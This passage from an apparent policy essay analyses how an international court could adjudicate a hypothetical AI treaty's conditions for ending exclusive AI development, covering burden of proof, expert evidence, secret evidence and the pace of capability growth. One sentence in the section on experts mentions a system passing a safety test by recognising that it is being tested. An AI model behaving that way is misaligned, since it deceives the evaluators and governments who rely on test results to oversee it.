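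An advisory opinion would avoid some of these problems. The UN General Assembly could request one without American or Chinese consent, since no state has a veto there. If the consortium became a UN specialised agency, the Assembly could also authorise it to request opinions itself. The members could agree in advance to treat the answer as decisive, as the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities provides for disputes between the UN and a member. Without such an agreement, the Court might refuse to answer if it thought the request was a way to decide a dispute between states without their consent.

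The question would have to be a legal one. The Assembly could probably ask whether the "known stock" includes chips that only one government knows about, but probably not whether inspectors monitor 95 per cent of the chips. It could also ask what "safely" means, even years before anyone claimed that the safety condition held. This may be the best use of an advisory opinion, because scientists would then know what they had to show.

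### Who has to prove what

The Court normally requires a state to prove the facts it asserts, so Eastland would have to prove that the conditions hold. Similarly, under the WTO's hormones ruling, the government that wanted sanctions lifted had to show that it had corrected the fault.

On the chip condition, Eastland could rely on the inspectors' register. Suppose the United States replied that it had found another 400,000 chips in undeclared warehouses. If these chips counted, inspectors would be monitoring 9.6 million of 10.4 million chips, or 92.3 per cent, and the condition would fail. The judges would first have to decide whether such chips belonged to the "known" stock, which is a question of interpretation that lawyers can answer. The United States would also have to prove that the chips existed.

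The test condition is even easier to prove. Eastland would produce the panel's certificate, and anyone who alleged an irregularity would have to prove it. The burden of proof matters most for the safety condition, because Eastland would have to prove a general claim about systems that nobody has built yet, while its opponents would only have to raise enough doubt.

The standard of proof determines how much doubt would defeat Eastland's claim. In its judgment on Bosnia's genocide claim against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charges were grave. Eastland accuses no one of wrongdoing, so the Court might well apply its usual standard, the balance of probabilities, and rule for Eastland if it thought safety 51 per cent likely.

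Whether 51 per cent is high enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that advanced AI can be developed safely. If the Court ends exclusivity, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it keeps exclusivity, it is wrong with probability *p*. Suppose wrongly ending exclusivity costs *r* times as much as wrongly keeping it. Ending it then has the lower expected cost only if

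*r* × (1 − *p*) < *p*, which means *p* > *r* / (*r* + 1).

If wrongly ending exclusivity is nine times as costly, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent.

| Cost of wrongly ending exclusivity, compared with wrongly keeping it | Probability of safety needed |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 25% |
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |
| 999 times | 99.9% |

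The balance of probabilities is therefore the right standard only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Few supporters of such a treaty would think they are, since they would have signed it to prevent a catastrophe.

No expert can work out the right ratio, because it depends on how people weigh different harms to different people. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is human extinction might choose 999 or more. Someone who expects a monopoly to delay medical treatments, or to give a few governments lasting power over the rest, might choose a much lower number. These people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the ratio. The choice is political, so governments should make it when they write the treaty. If they don't, the judges will make it implicitly when they decide how much proof to require.

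The ratio also depends on how soon Eastland could reapply. Suppose the harm from wrongly keeping exclusivity builds up evenly over time, and the ratio of nine assumes a mistaken refusal would last five years. If Eastland could reapply after one year, the harm from a mistaken refusal would fall to a fifth, the ratio would rise to 45 and the threshold would rise to almost 98 per cent. A treaty that allows frequent applications can therefore require stronger proof each time.

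The Court could also go wrong by considering the three conditions separately. If the judges thought each one 75 per cent likely, each would pass on the balance of probabilities. But if the conditions were independent, the chance that all three held would be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 per cent. They are probably related, so the chance would be higher, but the treaty should still specify that the standard applies to all three together.

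### Which experts could help

After *Pulp Mills*, the Court would probably want to question both sides' experts, and it could appoint its own. The questions it should ask them would depend on the condition.

| Condition | Useful experts | A question for them | A question for the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Auditors and chip engineers | How many chips of each type did the inspectors monitor each month? | Which chips count as "known", and does a week without monitoring restart the twelve months? |
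| Test | Evaluators who did not work on the test | Did the panel run every step in the protocol? | Was the panel properly accredited, and which version of the protocol applied? |
| Safety | Specialists in alignment, security and misuse | What could go wrong if other developers built such systems, and how likely is it? | How much risk is compatible with "safely"? |

The Court could get good answers about the chips much as it got a reliable survey of the coast from two geographers in Costa Rica's case against Nicaragua. The test condition would need even less science, because the treaty requires only a pass and the judges would not have to decide whether the protocol was a good measure of safety. If a system passed because it recognised that it was being tested, the panel's certificate might still satisfy the treaty's wording. The drafters could prevent this by letting the panel withdraw a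 pass.

The safety condition would be much harder. Under exclusivity, almost everyone with recent experience of the most advanced systems would work for the consortium or have worked for it. The Court could choose these people as experts, though their own work might be in dispute, or it could choose outsiders who had never seen such a system. The WTO had a similar problem with members of the committee that had assessed hormones. Governments could reduce the Court's problem by giving a small group of outside specialists full access from the treaty's first day and barring them from working for the consortium.

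### When the evidence is secret

Much of the evidence would be secret. The Court has dealt with this before, but its record would not reassure Eastland.

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania claimed that British warships had spied while passing through its waters in October 1946. One commander's report referred to naval orders called XCU and said that "the most was made of the opportunities to study Albanian defences". The International Court of Justice (1949) asked for the orders. Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

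The judges drew no conclusion against Britain from this. They relied on what the ships had done and held by fourteen votes to two that the passage was lawful. They did allow flexible inferences against Albania, but their reason was that Albania controlled the coast where the mines lay.

Bosnia met a similar obstacle. Serbia had produced records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out as military secrets. Bosnia thought these passages might show that Serbia was responsible for what Bosnian Serb forces had done. It twice asked the Court for complete copies, and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof. The Court refused both times, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions.

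IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* reports that Al-Khasawneh, then the Court's Vice-President, thought the Court should have used its power to demand the documents. There was reason to doubt that Serbia was only protecting its security. Memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* reproduces a press report in which lawyers said Belgrade had openly wanted the passages removed so they wouldn't harm its case at the Court.

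The effect of secrecy would differ between the three conditions. If the United States refused to show its evidence of hidden chips, the judges could leave those chips out of the count, which would weaken its case. The test's protocol would be public, but the exact questions would have to stay secret because otherwise developers could train their systems on them. A court-appointed expert could check the questions and answers, though the parties would have to trust that expert's account.

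Secrecy would hurt Eastland's case on the safety condition. The consortium would hold the best evidence, but Eastland would bear the burden of proof, and it would have no public records like the war crimes tribunal's to draw on.

The treaty could require the judges to assume that any evidence a state withheld was unfavourable to that state. That would be fair if a government was hiding evidence that AI was safe. But a government might also withhold evidence of danger because it described how to build a weapon, and the judges would then treat the missing evidence as a sign that AI was safe.

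A better approach would be to let an independent reviewer see everything and report what it had to leave out. METR did this in its November assessment of Anthropic. It kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The judges would still not see the secret evidence, but they would know how much of the reviewer's conclusion rested on it.

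### How much the judges should defer

Eastland's treaty has no certifier, so the Court would have no earlier decision to review on whether the conditions as a whole had been met. It would still have to decide how far to trust the inspectors and the panel.

The Bosnia judgment offers a good way to do this. The Court treated the war crimes tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive", because the accused had been able to question witnesses and both sides could appeal. It gave no weight to the charges in an indictment, which were only one side's allegations, but it accepted that a prosecutor's decision to leave out a genocide charge could be significant.

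By the same reasoning, the panel's pass would deserve a lot of weight if it had heard critics and published its reasons. A safety report by the consortium would deserve less, since the consortium would be assessing its own work. But if the consortium had never claimed that outsiders could develop advanced AI safely, that omission would count against Eastland.

For the chips, the judges could check the inspectors' arithmetic themselves and defer to them on how they identified each chip. A reasonableness test like the one in the whaling case would help least with the safety condition. Eastland's safety report and an American report that reached the opposite conclusion could both pass it, like the two trout surveys, so the judges would still need to choose between the reports or decide the issue by the burden of proof.

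### What the Court could order

Eastland should ask the Court for a declaration with practical consequences, not just one that AI is safe. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay asked for confirmation that it could keep operating its mill, and the ICJ saw no practical significance in the request because it had already rejected Argentina's claims. Eastland should ask for a declaration that the treaty no longer forbids its companies to train advanced systems. It could also ask the Court to order the other members to lift their restrictions on selling it chips.

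The Court could find that two of the conditions were met and the third was not. Exclusive development would continue, but the ruling would be useful if it settled the argument about chips and testing and left the governments with only safety to discuss.

A ruling in Eastland's favour could also go out of date. If the monitored share of chips fell to 90 per cent a month later, or if the panel withdrew its pass, governments would need to know whether exclusivity came back. A safety finding would be the hardest to undo, because nobody could reliably recall powerful systems once companies had released them.

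A state could apply for revision of the judgment if researchers discovered a serious flaw that the approved system already had when the Court ruled, but not if someone later invented a dangerous new way of using safe systems. The treaty should therefore specify when exclusivity returns, and it could delay the effect of any ruling by a few months to give members time to respond.

The treaty also needs to forbid anyone from building before the ruling. Otherwise, members could build at their own risk, as Uruguay could in *Pulp Mills*. Allowing this is tolerable when a court can order the builder to remove a mill or pay for the damage, but neither remedy would help much after an AI catastrophe.

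If Eastland started early, the other members could ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. The Court can decide such requests quickly. It took ten weeks on Argentina's request in 2006 and eight on Uruguay's.

### Whether the ruling would come too late

The full *Pulp Mills* case took about 47 months, from 4 May 2006 to 20 April 2010. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend held, the horizon would double about 13 times during a case as long as *Pulp Mills*:

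47 / 3.6 ≈ 13, and 2¹³ = 8,192.

If a model could do a 27-hour task when Eastland applied, its successor could do a task of about 221,000 hours, or 110 years of full-time work, by the time the Court gave judgment.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of the test results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A 10 per cent change would give about 12 to 14.5 doublings. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would introduce a bias.

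The link between the test results and real work is more doubtful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend.

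Exclusivity could also make progress slower than the trend METR measured while companies were competing. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would grow about 90-fold during the case.

This would affect the three conditions differently. The inspectors could send the Court new chip figures every month, so the judges could use the latest share. The panel's pass would still be valid under the treaty, but it would apply to a system far less capable than the newest ones. The meaning of the safety condition might change, because the experts would have given evidence about the advanced AI of one year and the judges would be ruling on that of several years later. The treaty could solve this by limiting certification to systems up to a stated level of capability, although the members would then need a new ruling for each level.

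### Chambers, deadlines and technical judges

A smaller chamber for AI cases might work faster than the full Court, but it would probably go unused unless members agreed in the treaty to send these cases to it. A case can go to a chamber only if both sides agree, and a government that is about to lose has little reason to help its opponent choose a different bench. In 1993 the Court set up a seven-judge chamber for environmental cases. Hungary and Slovakia sent their dispute about the Danube dams to the full Court that same year. No state ever sent the chamber a case, and in 2006 the Court stopped electing members to it.

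A chamber is also not necessarily quick. The one that decided *Gulf of Maine* took almost three years. The Court has a separate five-judge chamber of summary procedure for speedy cases, but the parties must request it and the Court has never used it.

Much of the delay in *Pulp Mills* came before the hearings. Argentina filed its first written case eight months after applying, and Uruguay answered six months later. The hearings did not begin until September 2009. The AI treaty could commit its members to one short round of written arguments, which they could jointly propose to the Court under its Rules. The judges could reject the proposal, so the members could not guarantee a deadline.

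The Court can act very quickly when the facts are not in dispute. In 1988 it took eight weeks to advise the General Assembly that the United States had to arbitrate its disagreement with the UN over a Palestinian office in New York. It could probably decide what "known stock" means almost as quickly. Judging the safety condition would take longer because each side would need time to study the other's evidence, and a shorter procedure would make mistakes more likely.

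Technically trained judges could follow that evidence more easily. The ICJ could only add assessors, who have no vote, but a treaty could create its own tribunal. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, states can choose a special arbitral tribunal of specialists in fields such as fisheries or navigation. They can also ask it only to establish the facts, and its findings then normally bind both sides.

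An AI tribunal of this kind could include two computer scientists among its seven members. They could stop a lawyer from misunderstanding a test result, and they would vote as well as advise. But they would come from the same small group as the experts, many of whom would have links to the consortium. The lawyers might also leave the technical questions to them, and then two people would in effect decide whether exclusivity ended.

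### Three possible roles for a court

In the hypothetical case, the Court has to decide for itself whether the AI conditions are met, because the treaty names no body to certify them. The drafters could have chosen among three roles for the Court.

The Court could make the certification itself. This would keep the decision away from the consortium, whose staff would have an interest in preserving their monopoly, and neither the United States nor China could veto the result. The Court would also have to publish its reasons. If the consortium were abusing its position, a smaller state might trust fifteen judges from different countries more than any body controlled by the consortium's main funders.

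However, the judges would be deciding a scientific question without continuous access to the systems, and perhaps years after the evidence was collected. If the treaty did not say how much risk was acceptable, they would have to decide that too. Nobody could appeal the ruling or make the Court correct a mistake, so the Court would itself be an unaccountable certifier, even if it were honest. It seems suited to ruling on the chip condition, but poorly suited to deciding whether advanced AI is safe.

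Alternatively, a technical body could certify the conditions and the Court could review its decision. Vermeer and Akande note that the main treaty on civil aviation already lets states appeal to the Court from decisions of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. A 2015 agreement on olive oil and table olives also provides for such appeals. In 2020 the Court rejected appeals by several Arab states against the ICAO Council's decisions to hear complaints from Qatar, but those appeals concerned the Council's jurisdiction, not a technical finding.

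The technical body could work inside the consortium every day, and the Court could check whether its members were independent and whether their conclusions followed from their evidence. This review would resemble what the judges did well in the whaling case. The technical body would have to explain its conclusions, and the judges would not need to repeat its tests.

The disadvantage is that a coherent explanation can still be wrong. If the Court looked only for obvious faults, it might approve a certification that most specialists thought reckless. If it looked more closely, it would again be deciding the science itself. A second stage would also take time, and a court that cancels a certification may leave the question undecided, as happened with the hormones ban. The treaty would need to keep exclusivity in place until the technical body decides again, and set a date by which it must do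 so.

The Court should also be able to review refusals. Otherwise, a certifier could keep exclusivity going forever by finding fault with every application or by never answering. A deadline would help, with a right to go to the Court if the certifier missed it.

The third option is for the Court to rule only on procedure, deciding whether the panel had the right members, used the correct protocol and heard the objecting states. Judges are good at such questions and could answer them quickly, often without seeing secret evidence. This role is the easiest to put in a treaty because governments that would never let a court decide whether AI was safe might accept it. It is also enough for the test condition, which is about whether a panel followed a procedure.

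Reviewing only procedure would give too little protection for the safety condition. A panel could follow every rule and still approve something dangerous, or refuse to approve something safe. The Court would have to accept either result, so nobody could review the panel's most important judgment. Procedural rulings can also lack consequences, as Argentina found in *Pulp Mills*, so an AI treaty would need a clause voiding any certification made by the wrong procedure.

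The Court's best role on the safety condition therefore seems to be reviewing a technical body's decision. It could still count the chips itself and rule only on the procedure used for the safety test. Governments would have to settle in advance which body decides each question, or they could spend years arguing about it, as in the Indus Waters dispute. They would also have to set the standard of proof, which depends on how bad it would be to wrongly find the conditions met compared with wrongly finding them unmet. If governments cannot agree on that, neither a technical body nor a court can settle it from the evidence.
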